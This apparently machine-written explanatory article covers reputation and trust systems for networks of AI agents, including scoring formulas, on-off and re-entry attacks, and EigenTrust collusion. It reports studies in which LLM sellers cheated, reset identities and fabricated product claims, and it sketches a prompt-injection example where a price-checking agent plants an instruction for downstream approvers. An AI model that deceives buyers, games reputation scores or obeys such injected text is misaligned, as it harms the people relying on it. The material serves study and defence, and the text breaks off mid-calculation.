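# Reputation and Trust Among Interacting AI Agents: How Consensus Is Manipulated and How Failures Cascade

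## Trust, reputation and networks of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly planning a step, acting through its tools and observing the result. Most agents today run on a large language model, and a growing number interact with one another. One agent delegates part of a job to another, reads its report, rates its work, or votes with it on a decision. Each of these interactions requires some way to decide how much to trust an agent whose workings the other cannot inspect.

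Trust and reputation systems try to determine which agents to trust, using records of past dealings and reports from others who have dealt with them. Online auction sites such as eBay introduced the first of these systems on the web, for human buyers and sellers. When agents replace people, the old weaknesses remain and some new ones appear. An attacker can fabricate a good reputation or persuade a group to accept a wrong answer. An honest mistake can do as much damage if every agent in a chain assumes the previous agent's output is correct.

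Suppose a traveller wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo for under €300 and gives the job to an AI travel agent, T. T hires a flight-search agent, F. F finds a fare of €280 and hires a price-checking agent, C, to confirm that the airline still offers it. C reports to F, and F reports to T. Before T pays, a panel of three more agents, P1, P2 and P3, discusses the booking and votes on it. The traveller sees the ticket but none of the exchanges between the agents.

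### Trust, reputation and recommendation

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007), following the sociologist Diego Gambetta, defines trust as the subjective probability with which A expects B to perform an action on which A's welfare depends. In software, trust is a number, or a tendency of the model, that governs how readily A uses what B sends. Trust has a direction, since F may trust C while C has formed no expectation about F. It also has a scope, since trusting C to check prices gives F no reason to let C choose the airline.

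Deciding whether to rely on someone takes more than an estimate of how likely they are to be reliable. Jøsang calls that estimate "reliability trust" and the willingness to depend on someone or something "decision trust". He gives the example of an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. A sensible person would refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but would do so in a real fire, even though their estimate of the rope's strength is the same in both cases.

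A little arithmetic shows how far the two can come apart. Let *p* be the probability that C is right, *g* the gain from relying on C when it is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. Relying on C pays on average when

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, which is the same as *p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Say F puts *p* at 0.8, and a correct check saves €40. If the ticket is refundable for a €20 fee, the threshold is 20/60, or about 0.33, and F should go ahead. If the ticket is non-refundable and a wrong check wastes the whole €280, the threshold rises to 280/320, or 0.875, and F should not go ahead. This rule is too simple for some cases. Jøsang cites Falcone and Castelfranchi's objection that some losses are intolerable however unlikely they are. From here on, "trust" means the estimate, and the decision to rely on it is a separate step.

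An agent's reputation is a collective measure of its reliability, based on ratings and reports from many members of a community. Trust is one party's own judgment and may contradict reputation. Someone can sensibly say "I trust you despite your bad reputation", because private experience usually outweighs hearsay. A party with no private experience of an agent has only hearsay to rely on. If agent F tells agent T that agent C checks prices well, the value of that recommendation to T depends on whether F is honest and whether F can tell a good price-checker from a bad one.

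### Identity, permission and expected conduct

People also use the word "trust" when they mean an agent's identity or its permissions, which are not expectations about its behaviour. When C offers its services, a digital signature may show F who C is, and a list of permissions shows what C is allowed to do. Neither gives F much evidence about whether C will check the price properly. Jøsang's 2009 tutorial, also titled *Trust and Reputation Systems*, distinguishes these as identity trust, access trust and service provision trust.

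Mistaking a secure connection for an honest site has done harm before. Banks once taught their customers to look for a padlock in the browser, but browsers showed the same padlock on fraudulent sites. Security engineers have good tools for identity and permission, which Jøsang calls "hard" security. "Soft" security protects against a properly identified party that does poor or deceitful work, and it depends on the community noticing and remembering such behavior.

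Official work on agents has begun with identity and access control. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry separate questions about how to identify agents, authenticate them and authorise what they do. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources from the project's first phase. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves out the agents whose likely conduct is hardest to judge.

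In *SoK*, a survey of more than 200 papers on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) trace many different attacks to permissions that stay fixed while an agent's trustworthiness changes as it runs. For example, C might pass every check, then read a web page with planted instructions and still keep all its access. They propose authorisation that adapts to risk as the agent runs, which requires some ongoing measure of trust.

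What could such a measure draw on? Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six bases on which one agent might rely on another:

- credentials that a third party has signed;
- the agent's own claims about itself;
- cryptographic proof of what it did;
- a stake, meaning money it forfeits for misconduct;
- reputation;
- constraint, meaning technical limits on what it can do at all.

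Hu and Rong call constraint a substitute for trust, which sets it apart from the other bases. If T's payment card has a €300 limit, T can lose no more than €300 of the traveller's money, however badly F and C behave. They conclude that no single basis suffices, and they recommend requiring proof and stake before high-impact actions and using reputation as an extra layer. Their comparison is conceptual, and they did not test the ranking experimentally, but the finding that reputation is not enough by itself recurs wherever people have tried to rely on it alone.

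### Three settings, drawn as graphs

A group of agents forms a graph in which each agent is a node and a link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call to a program or a file that both can edit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines the terms similarly. To represent trust, we give each link a direction and a weight between 0 and 1. The weight from A to B is how much A relies on what B sends. The weights here are invented.

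```
Team      T --0.9--> F       T --0.8--> C

Panel     P1 --0.3--> P2     P1 --0.2--> P3
          P2 --0.4--> P1     P2 --0.1--> P3
          P3 --0.3--> P1     P3 --0.3--> P2

Market    T --0.9--> F --0.8--> C
          T --- ? ---> C
```

In a team, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. If a single company owned T, F and C, then T could be the orchestrator and deal with F and C directly, making the graph a star. Everything passes through the orchestrator, so it can catch a worker's error, but nobody is in a position to catch its own errors. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found few deliberately connected systems of agents. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent assigns parts of a job to workers that run in parallel.

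In a panel, peers discuss a question and then vote. Every member can hear every other, so *n* agents have *n* × (*n* − 1) directed links, which is 6 for the three approvers and 20 for a panel of five. The weights here describe how much each view influences an agent's opinion. P1 above gives 0.3 to P2 and 0.2 to P3, which leaves 0.5 for its own starting view. Designers use panels for redundancy, assuming that several agents are less likely to be wrong than one.

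In an open market, strangers hire each other, so most of the weights are missing. T has never dealt with C, and a missing weight is different from a weight of zero, which would mean that T knows C to be useless. Reputation systems exist largely to fill in the missing weights, and public registries such as ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, aim to do this for agents. Part of this market already exists. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, describe a design in which a client agent pays, a provider agent does the work, and an evaluator agent judges whether the work meets the terms. They also repeat an unaudited figure of over $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, with neither escrow nor verification.

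Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents, which is separate from the shape of the graph. Within one organisation, trust rests on provenance, because the company knows where each agent came from. Where several organisations share a framework, the framework mediates trust. In the open environment, trust is "verified or absent". A panel could operate in any of these settings. The travel booking mixes these settings if T's company runs the three approvers while F and C come from the market.

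The possible failures depend partly on whether the agents share a goal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate despite a common goal. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent given a vague request fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Conflict is failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when sellers who should compete fix a price.

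Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these: private information (information asymmetries), small changes in a network that have large effects (network effects), training and competition that favour bad behaviour (selection pressures), feedback between agents that adapt to one another (destabilising dynamics), difficulty making credible promises or earning a reputation (commitment and trust), goals or abilities that only the group has (emergent agency), and new openings for attack (multi-agent security). The list includes no estimate of how likely each factor is. Reputation falls mostly under commitment and trust, and the spread of errors under network effects.

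### How agents differ from human sellers and file-sharing peers

Much of the theory of reputation developed around auction sites and file-sharing networks. Identities were easy to replace there too, since a seller with a ruined record could open a new account. With AI agents, the worker can also be copied. A fake seller has no goods to ship, but a copied agent has all the skill of the original and can earn real ratings for real work under a thousand names. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and legal liability do little to deter an agent whose identity may not exist tomorrow. Hu and Rong cite an older result by Friedman and Resnick that even an ideal reputation system needs plentiful honest feedback and identities that are hard to fake.

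Many of these workers also run on the same underlying model. Two human sellers may both be careless, but they seldom make exactly the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two people guessing blindly among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. If P1, P2 and P3 run on one model, three votes for the booking may provide little more evidence than one. However, a newcomer running on a well-known model can benefit from that model's reputation, much as a new employee benefits from the firm's, an effect that Jøsang credits to work by Tadelis on group reputation.

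A reputation system must also decide what a record belongs to. C may have checked ten thousand prices correctly before its operator changes its prompt or moves it to a new model. The name and score then carry over to what may be a different price-checker. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends an identity that binds together the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. This helps, but the system must still decide which updates create a new identity. If every update does, C keeps losing a record that was probably still informative, and if none does, an operator can build a good reputation with a careful model and then swap in a cheap one. Booth and colleagues ask industry whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and the question is still open.

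The last difference is in the messages. Malware in file-sharing networks needed a program to run, but a language model takes in data and commands as the same kind of text, so an ordinary sentence can be enough. C might reply that the fare is still €280 and add that approvers should treat the booking as already authorised. If F copies the reply into its report, the panel reads an instruction from an agent it never hired. This is prompt injection, and a record of accurate prices does not reveal the danger it creates in a link. Hu and Rong conclude that someone can manipulate an agent with an excellent record, at run time, into acting against that record.

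### The loop between reputation and results

Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe a cycle in which parties rate each other after a transaction, the system turns the ratings into a score, and the score helps others decide whom to deal with next. Good behaviour therefore brings future business, an effect that Jøsang and Ismail (2002) call the "shadow of the future", borrowing the political scientist Robert Axelrod's phrase. Without it, a stranger may do better by cheating once and leaving. In a simulated market in Jøsang's 2009 tutorial, software sellers tried to profit by being dishonest, but the reputation system enforced honesty.

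The same cycle occurs in markets, orchestrated systems and panels. An orchestrator sends the next task to the worker whose earlier results have held up, and a panel gives more weight to the member who has been right before. Reputation therefore determines which agents are believed as well as which are hired, and the result of each choice becomes part of the chosen agent's record.

This is also how the loop goes wrong. Say C has a score of 0.80 and a rival has 0.78, a gap that could easily be due to luck. If F always hires the leader, C gets every job and every new rating, and nobody learns whether the rival was better. Blame can also fall on the wrong agent. When the fare turns out to be €340, the traveller gives T a bad rating, because T is the only agent the traveller knows. The error may have been C's, but C's score won't change unless somebody kept a record of which agent supplied which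 number.

Worse, the "result" may be an opinion. Suppose the panel approves bookings partly because C has a good reputation, and the market counts each approval as a success for C. C's good reputation then raises its own score. To prevent this circularity, Jøsang's rule is that referrals should be based only on first-hand experience. For the booking, this means comparing C's report with the price the airline actually charged.

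## Computing a reputation from past behaviour

Scoring an agent by the share of its past jobs that went well works badly for short records, because an agent with one success and no failures would score a perfect 1. The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002, fixes this, and researchers still use it as a baseline for AI agents.

Let *p* be the probability that C, the price-checking agent, does a job correctly. Nobody knows *p*, so the method starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. C then does *r* jobs well and *s* jobs badly. For any given *p*, the chance of that record is proportional to

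*p*ʳ × (1 − *p*)ˢ.

Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the values of *p* that make the record likely. The result is a beta distribution, and its average is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

That average is C's score. An agent with no record scores 1/2, and an agent with seven successes and one failure scores 8/10. If C has 48 successes and no failures, it scores 49/50, or 0.98. Jøsang and Ismail also let customers split a rating, so a half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to both the success and failure counts. Counts from different customers add together, as long as no report is included twice.

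The score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent with 3 successes and no failures scores 0.80, and so does an agent with 79 successes and 19 failures. The standard deviation is 0.16 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. One more failure would lower the first agent's score to 0.67 but the second's only to 0.79. When a mistake would be serious, F might prefer a cautious estimate to the average. For an agent that has never failed, the probability that its true reliability is below some value *x* is *x* to the power *r* + 1. So there is a 5% chance that C's reliability is below 0.94, and a 5% chance that the reliability of the agent with three successes is below 0.47.

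All of this relies on the beta model's assumption that each party has a fixed probability of success, *p* (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). An agent that chooses when to cheat breaks that assumption.

### The on-off attack

In an on-off attack, an agent behaves well until others trust it and then exploits the trust. Say C's 48 successes were all checks on €28 coach tickets. A dishonest seller now offers C a cut for confirming €280 flights that don't exist, and C confirms five of them. Its score falls to 49/55, or 0.89. F needed a score above 0.875 before relying on C for a non-refundable €280 ticket, so F would still rely on C for a sixth fake flight and lose the money. The score stays high because the formula counts jobs without weighting them by price, even though the five flights cost more than all 48 coach tickets combined.

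Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, call this weakness value imbalance. Jøsang and Ismail had already offered an optional remedy, weighting each rating by the job's value. If a €280 job counts ten times as much as a €28 job, the five frauds add 50 to *s* and C's score drops to 49/100.

They also proposed a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the old *r* and *s* by λ, so that older jobs count for less. With λ = 1 all jobs count equally, and with λ = 0 only the last one counts. The table applies both remedies to C. Its last column gives the number of honest coach-ticket checks C would then need before F trusted it with a €280 flight again.

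| Scoring rule | After 48 honest small jobs | After 5 large frauds | Small jobs needed to regain F's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beta score | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Forgetting, λ = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 20 |
| Large jobs count ten times | 0.98 | 0.49 | 309 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.14 | 41 |

Forgetting exposes the fraud quickly, but it also lets the attacker's score recover quickly. An attacker who knows λ can do 20 cheap jobs, cheat again and repeat. In a simulation in *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018), the attacker's score likewise swung between high and low under an average that favoured recent behaviour. It stayed low under a rule that gave past bad behaviour more weight than current good behaviour. Trust recovered slowly with forgetting in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019), but probably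 in large part because that design also included a circuit breaker, which tripped at the first sign of the attack. Without forgetting, an attacker's trust fell from 0.82 but was back at 0.80 after only four more tasks.

Each of these defences can also lower an honest agent's score. Under forgetting, *r* can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which caps the score. At λ = 0.9, a perfect agent can score at most 0.917. At λ = 0.8, the cap is 0.857, so no agent could ever qualify for the non-refundable ticket. Under weighting by value, a single mistake on a large job lowers the score sharply. If C had made one innocent error on a €280 flight after its 48 successes, its score would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.82.

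Another common defence is to make trust fall faster than it rises, which *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) treats as the test of whether a system resists on-off attacks. If every failure counts as ten, though, an honest agent that gets 2% of its jobs wrong would settle at a score of about 0.83 instead of 0.98. Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, try to spare such agents by separating temporary errors from disguised misbehaviour, and tested their scheme in a simulated wireless sensor network. Telling the two apart is likely to be harder with language models, because a price that C made up by accident looks just like one it was paid to make up.

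Some attacks don't depend on the formula. Kerr and Cohen simulated a market in which buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them only after 14 days. If C handled 50 checks a day with that delay, it could cheat 700 times before the first complaint affected its score. An agent that plans to leave the market can ignore its score. Kerr and Cohen tested several reputation systems, including the beta system, against sellers that used such tactics, assuming that buyers always reported honestly. The sellers still cheated successfully, and they didn't need to know which system the market used.

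### Fresh identities and the distrust of newcomers

With value weighting, the cheating C ends up at 0.49, while a new agent starts at 0.50. C's operator would therefore get a higher score by registering again under a new name. Under the plain beta score, the same is true for any agent with more failures than successes.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how a community is harmed when its members can change identities freely. Players meet in random pairs each round. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gains 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by newcomers. If identities are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by punishing whoever cheated in the previous round. But if players can change identities freely, one can cheat a cooperator,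 gain 2, and return under a new name with no record of cheating.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer must cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat it in return, just often enough that nobody gains by starting again. This lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α).

The average is about 0.95 when 10% of players leave each round and about 0.86 when 25% leave. The dues therefore lower the average more in a market where agents come and go quickly, as AI agents may well do.

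Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than dues, which take something from newcomers and give it to established players. Trusting newcomers until they do something wrong would be kinder, but established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make a fresh start unattractive, and dues create that gap most efficiently. Friedman and Resnick also considered distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody had cheated, but in a large population somebody slips up almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted.

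A platform could build dues into the beta formula by starting every agent with four imaginary failures instead of one. A newcomer would then score 0.2, so the cheating C, at 0.48, would be better off keeping its old name. But an honest newcomer would need 28 straight successes to pass 0.875, instead of the 7 required by the ordinary formula.

Entry fees are an alternative, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may shut out a poor but honest participant. Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where a trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym per market and uses cryptography so that even the intermediary can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to tie the identifier to the operator, since one operator can run any number of copies. The operator's good and bad agents would then share a record.

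### What a single score hides

An honest record can mislead when the next job is of a different kind, or when customers had no good way to check the earlier work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a reputation system for software agents that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of task.

Every completed job adds an entry to a card. The entry records the agent, the task, the method and strength of the check, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. Running automated tests ranks as a stronger check than analysing code without running it, and having an expert actively try to break the work ranks above both. When a new job arrives, a "policy engine" reads the relevant card. It ranks the candidates and decides what data and tools the chosen agent may use, how much money that agent must put at risk, and how closely to check its work.

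Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two agents for a security audit of software that controls $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Agent β has done only 50 debugging jobs, at 88%, but it has also done 30 security audits at 85%, according to expert reviewers. A single beta score over all these jobs would favour α, with about 0.92 against 0.86 for β. AgentReputation picks β because it doesn't count the debugging jobs.

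Separate cards aren't enough, because the system still has to discount weak checks. In the example, α has also done ten security jobs, which only automated scanners checked. If all ten passed, α's beta score on the security card would be 0.92 against 0.83 for β, and α would win again. If each scanner result counted for a tenth of an expert review, α's score would fall to 0.67. But the one-tenth is invented. Chishti and colleagues only rank the checks, and they list measuring how much to discount each one as an open problem.

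Splitting a record also leaves less history on each card, so an agent with 30 jobs spread over ten cards is nearly a newcomer on each. The entries don't record which model the agent runs on, so an operator could still swap in a cheaper one and keep the card. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design in an experiment.

### Reputation in simulated markets of language models

A score can deter cheating only if a bad score harms the agent. In two of three market simulations from 2026, bad scores did sellers little or no harm.

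*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets for services like car repair, where the customer can't easily tell which repair was necessary. Copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Each buyer had either a big or a small problem. A big treatment cost the seller 6 and fixed either problem, while a small treatment cost 2 and fixed only small problems. Sellers could profit by giving the small treatment and charging for the big one. In some markets buyers could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, and in others the researchers shuffled the sellers' names every round.

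Letting buyers recognise sellers didn't reliably help them. When the researchers told sellers to maximise their own payoff, the sellers planned to under-treat almost every big problem in both kinds of market. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers together earned 55 when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. When the researchers gave sellers no particular goal, the effect reversed, and buyers earned 184 with recognition and 103 without. Most of the trouble came from the buyers, who looked at prices and kept going back to cheap sellers who had cheated them.

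The sellers' instructions mattered far more than their reputations. Sellers told to maximise the joint payoff rarely cheated. Sellers told to care only about fairness rarely under-treated anyone, although they often sold the big treatment for a small problem. Erlei and Meub also told all the agents when the game would end, which in theory removes the incentive to protect a reputation. Sellers have no reason to be honest in round 16, the last round, so a good reputation is worth nothing in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

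In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate abuse of the reputation score. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3, but a seller who passed it off as high-quality got $8, for a profit of $6 rather than the $4 earned on a real high-quality product. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

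In each round, the researchers asked the sellers whether they would exploit the five weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen had described. These are the shares of answers that chose to exploit:

- cheating in the final round: 100%;
- dropping a bad record and re-entering under a new identity: 63%;
- cheating at the start, before anyone has a record: 43%;
- cutting prices to buy a good reputation quickly: 23%;
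- cheating while ratings are delayed: 16%.

These figures probably overstate how often the agents would have thought of these tricks themselves, because each question described the trick and offered it as one of two options. The re-entry question also told sellers that they had already collected many bad reviews for fraud. The sellers' actions are better evidence. They reset their identities about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

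Lei and colleagues then let sellers attach a "warrant" to a product, a stake that the seller loses if the claim is false. A buyer could challenge a warranted claim for $1, and a seller caught faking high quality lost $8, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. Fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. Warrants reduced fakes much less when the researchers told sellers that competitors were slashing prices, from 9.8 per run without warrants to 8.0 with them.

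This is good evidence for warrants but weak evidence against reputation. The buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller that cared only about profit would have faked every product, but GPT-4o was more honest and faked about one in eight.

Bad scores did cost sales in Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*. Language models wrote product listings for 30 competing merchants, using real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80% of the features they added were false, even though their instructions told them to be honest. The platform couldn't check the claims and saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for this situation, called CARP. With *R* for the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *D* for its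 complaint rate, the seller's reputation falls each round by

*c* × (1 + *kR*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

and it also recovers a little each round. The constant *c* sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075 here, forgives the complaints that even an honest seller receives. The constant *k*, about 3.6, makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for a highly rated seller. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so that each complaint against one stands for more undetected lying.

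Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP and 96% under the beta score, which has no threshold for mistaken complaints. Sellers that lied lost reputation and then customers, so CARP protected buyers even from those that kept lying.

The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants lied. Fabrication dropped only when the merchant also received a short note after each fall in its score, suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales, without mentioning honesty. For the two models that lied most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, the penalty and note together cut the fabrication rate by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the cuts were 0.17 and 0.34. A generic note sent at the same times had no effect, and explaining the penalty in the prompt from the start left fabrication near 0.5.

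These figures come from merchants that kept the lesson in memory. Merchants without that memory became honest while their scores were falling and started lying again once the scores recovered, which is in effect an unplanned on-off attack. A platform can control the penalty, but the note would have to come from the merchant's operator, who controls the prompt. An operator who profits from lying has little reason to remind its agent to stop.

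Yang and colleagues also told merchants to exploit CARP by limiting their lies to stay just under the complaint threshold. The models couldn't judge the limit and lied too much. Their reputations collapsed, but they still misled between 24 and 35% of buyers. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have stayed under the threshold and kept its reputation while misleading only about 2%. That figure depends on how informative the complaints are. If mistaken complaints became four times as common, the platform would have to raise the threshold, and the same merchant could mislead 12.5% of buyers without penalty.

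## Passing trust on through recommendations

The beta score adds up customers' ratings as though every customer were equally honest and equally good at judging. The travel agent T knows the price checker C only through F, so T has to decide how much to trust what F says about C. If F is only repeating what another agent told it, T has to judge the whole chain of recommendations.

### Is trust transitive?

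A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C, as "taller than" does. Trust is often not transitive. In Jøsang's example, Bob is a babysitter whom Alice trusts, and Eric is the mechanic Bob relies on. It doesn't follow that Alice should leave her child with Eric, or even let him repair her car.

Jøsang concludes that trust is transitive only under certain conditions. He separates functional trust, which is trust in someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trust in someone's ability to recommend others for it. In a valid chain, the last link is functional and every earlier link is referral. The job at the end must also fall within the scope of every earlier link. If Alice trusts Bob's judgement of mechanics in general, she can take his advice on who should change a wheel, but trusting his advice on wheel changes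 alone doesn't justify taking his advice on mechanics in general. *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, by Jøsang and Pope, sets out such requirements for whole networks. So T's good experience with F's flight searches is no reason to accept F's opinion of C. T needs a separate record of how F's recommendations turned out.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, used one score for both the quality of a peer's files and the reliability of its ratings. They were trying to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, and they argued that peers who provide honest files are also likely to rate others honestly. Using one score makes a system much simpler, but an attacker can exploit it by doing honest work and giving dishonest ratings.

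Other researchers think transitive trust is undesirable. *Why isn't trust transitive?* warns that B can sometimes, in effect, add to A's trust assumptions. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, calls this "promiscuous" transitivity. If Alice must trust everyone Bob trusts, and Bob keeps his list private, she can end up trusting someone she knows to be an attacker. Christianson sees trust as a risky substitute for knowledge, so he wants systems to require as little of it as possible. T could avoid the problem entirely by checking the fare with the airline.

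The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Jøsang's chains assume that Bob tells Alice about Eric and that Alice then decides how much weight to give Bob's advice. Christianson mainly objects to trust that spreads without Alice's knowledge.

He also gives an example that is awkward for both sides. Bob recommends Carol's garage to Alice because he has always had excellent service there. But Carol treats Bob well because she fancies him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob was honest and his own trust in Carol was justified, so Alice would learn to discount his advice only after following it and being disappointed. Similarly, C might use its best model for F, which sends it a hundred jobs a day, and a cheap one for T.

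### Discounting a recommendation

If T does use a recommendation, it should presumably trust C less than the recommender does. Subjective logic is one way to work out how much less. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, describes it as an extension of probabilistic logic that also expresses uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. A record of *r* successes and *s* failures converts to

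*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

If an unknown agent is as likely to be good as bad, the expected reliability is *b* + *u*/2, which equals the beta score.

Now suppose T's opinion of F as a recommender is (*b*₁, *d*₁, *u*₁) and F's opinion of C is (*b*₂, *d*₂, *u*₂). The usual discounting rule gives T this opinion of C:

*b* = *b*₁ × *b*₂, *d* = *b*₁ × *d*₂, *u* = *d*₁ + *u*₁ + *b*₁ × *u*₂.

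T adopts F's belief and disbelief only as far as it believes in F, and the rest becomes uncertainty.

Suppose F has never used C either, but has heard about it from H, a hotel-booking agent, which makes a chain of three links. The records in this example are invented.

| Opinion | Record | *b* | *d* | *u* | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T on F's recommendations | 7 good, 1 bad | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
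| F on H's recommendations | 16 good, 2 bad | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| H on C's price checks | 48 good, 0 bad | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| F on C, through H | none | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| T on C, through F and H | none | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

A non-refundable €280 ticket required a score above 0.875. F would barely accept C for that job and T would not, although both relied on the same 48 price checks.

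Multiplying the three scores would give 0.67, and the product would keep falling towards zero as the chain grew. A long chain of favourable recommendations would then make C look like a cheat. Under the discounting rule, the expected reliability falls towards 0.5, the score of a stranger. The same happens if T is sure that F is a hopeless judge, since T then learns nothing from F.

The rule is less safe when several chains meet. Suppose two more agents, which T trusts as much as it trusts F, have also heard about C from H. If T treats the three recommendations as independent and adds up the evidence, its estimate of C rises from 0.77 to 0.89. T would now buy the non-refundable ticket, even though nobody has seen C do any more work. This is why Jøsang prefers that Bob pass on Claire's recommendation unaltered, rather than his own opinion based on it. If the agents here did the same, T could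 see that all three recommendations came from H.

Real networks contain many overlapping chains of recommendations. An early method dropped the most uncertain chains until the rest could be combined, which could lose information. In *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, Jøsang and Bhuiyan avoided this loss by splitting shared links instead, and compared the two methods in a simulation.

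### EigenTrust

Discounting gives each agent its own view of C, whereas EigenTrust computes one score per agent for the whole network. Each agent first subtracts its bad dealings with each other agent from its good ones. Suppose T has had 9 good dealings and 1 bad one with F, 3 good and 1 bad with H, and 1 good and 4 bad with a seller called X. The differences are 8, 2 and −3. EigenTrust sets negative numbers to zero and divides each result by their total, so T gives 0.8 of its trust to F, 0.2 to H and none to X. These shares form T's row in a matrix that Kamvar and colleagues call *C* (unrelated to the price checker C).

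Because every row adds up to 1, an agent can't gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. But the rows leave out some information. T gives X the same zero as a stranger, even though X cheated T. The shares are also only relative, so an agent that knows two mediocre sellers gives each of them 0.5, just as it would if both were excellent.

T next asks the agents it trusts for their rows, and weights each answer by its trust in the agent that gave it. Then it asks the agents that those agents trust, and so on. Each round multiplies the current list of scores by *Cᵀ*, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. In a suitably connected network, everyone eventually arrives at the same list, whoever they asked first. Multiplying this list by *Cᵀ* leaves it unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector, hence the name.

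Kamvar and colleagues also describe the scores using a random walk. A walker at one agent moves to another with a probability equal to the share of its trust that the first agent gives the second. An agent's score is the fraction of time that the walker spends there. A group of colluders who rate only each other therefore traps any walker that enters it.

To free the walker, EigenTrust sends it back to a trusted starting point with probability *a* at each step. The full rule is

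*t* = (1 − *a*)*Cᵀt* + *ap*,

where *t* is the list of scores and *p* divides the restarts among agents trusted in advance, such as the network's founders. An agent that trusts nobody yet simply uses *p* as its row.

### What colluders gain

Suppose honest agents give 5% of their trust to a group of colluders, perhaps because the colluders do some good work. The colluders pass trust only among themselves. Let *a* be 0.15, let *p* contain only honest agents, and let *m* be the colluders' share of all trust. In each round they receive 5% of what the honest agents hold and keep everything they already have, and both amounts shrink by the factor 0.85:

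*m* = 0.85 × [0.05 × (1 − *m*) + *m*].

Collecting the terms in *m* gives 0.1925*m* = 0.0425, so *m* is about 0.22. If the colluders start with no trust, they hold 4% of all trust after one round, 8% after two and 10% after three, before levelling off at 22%.

If they passed all their trust back to honest agents instead, the last term would disappear:

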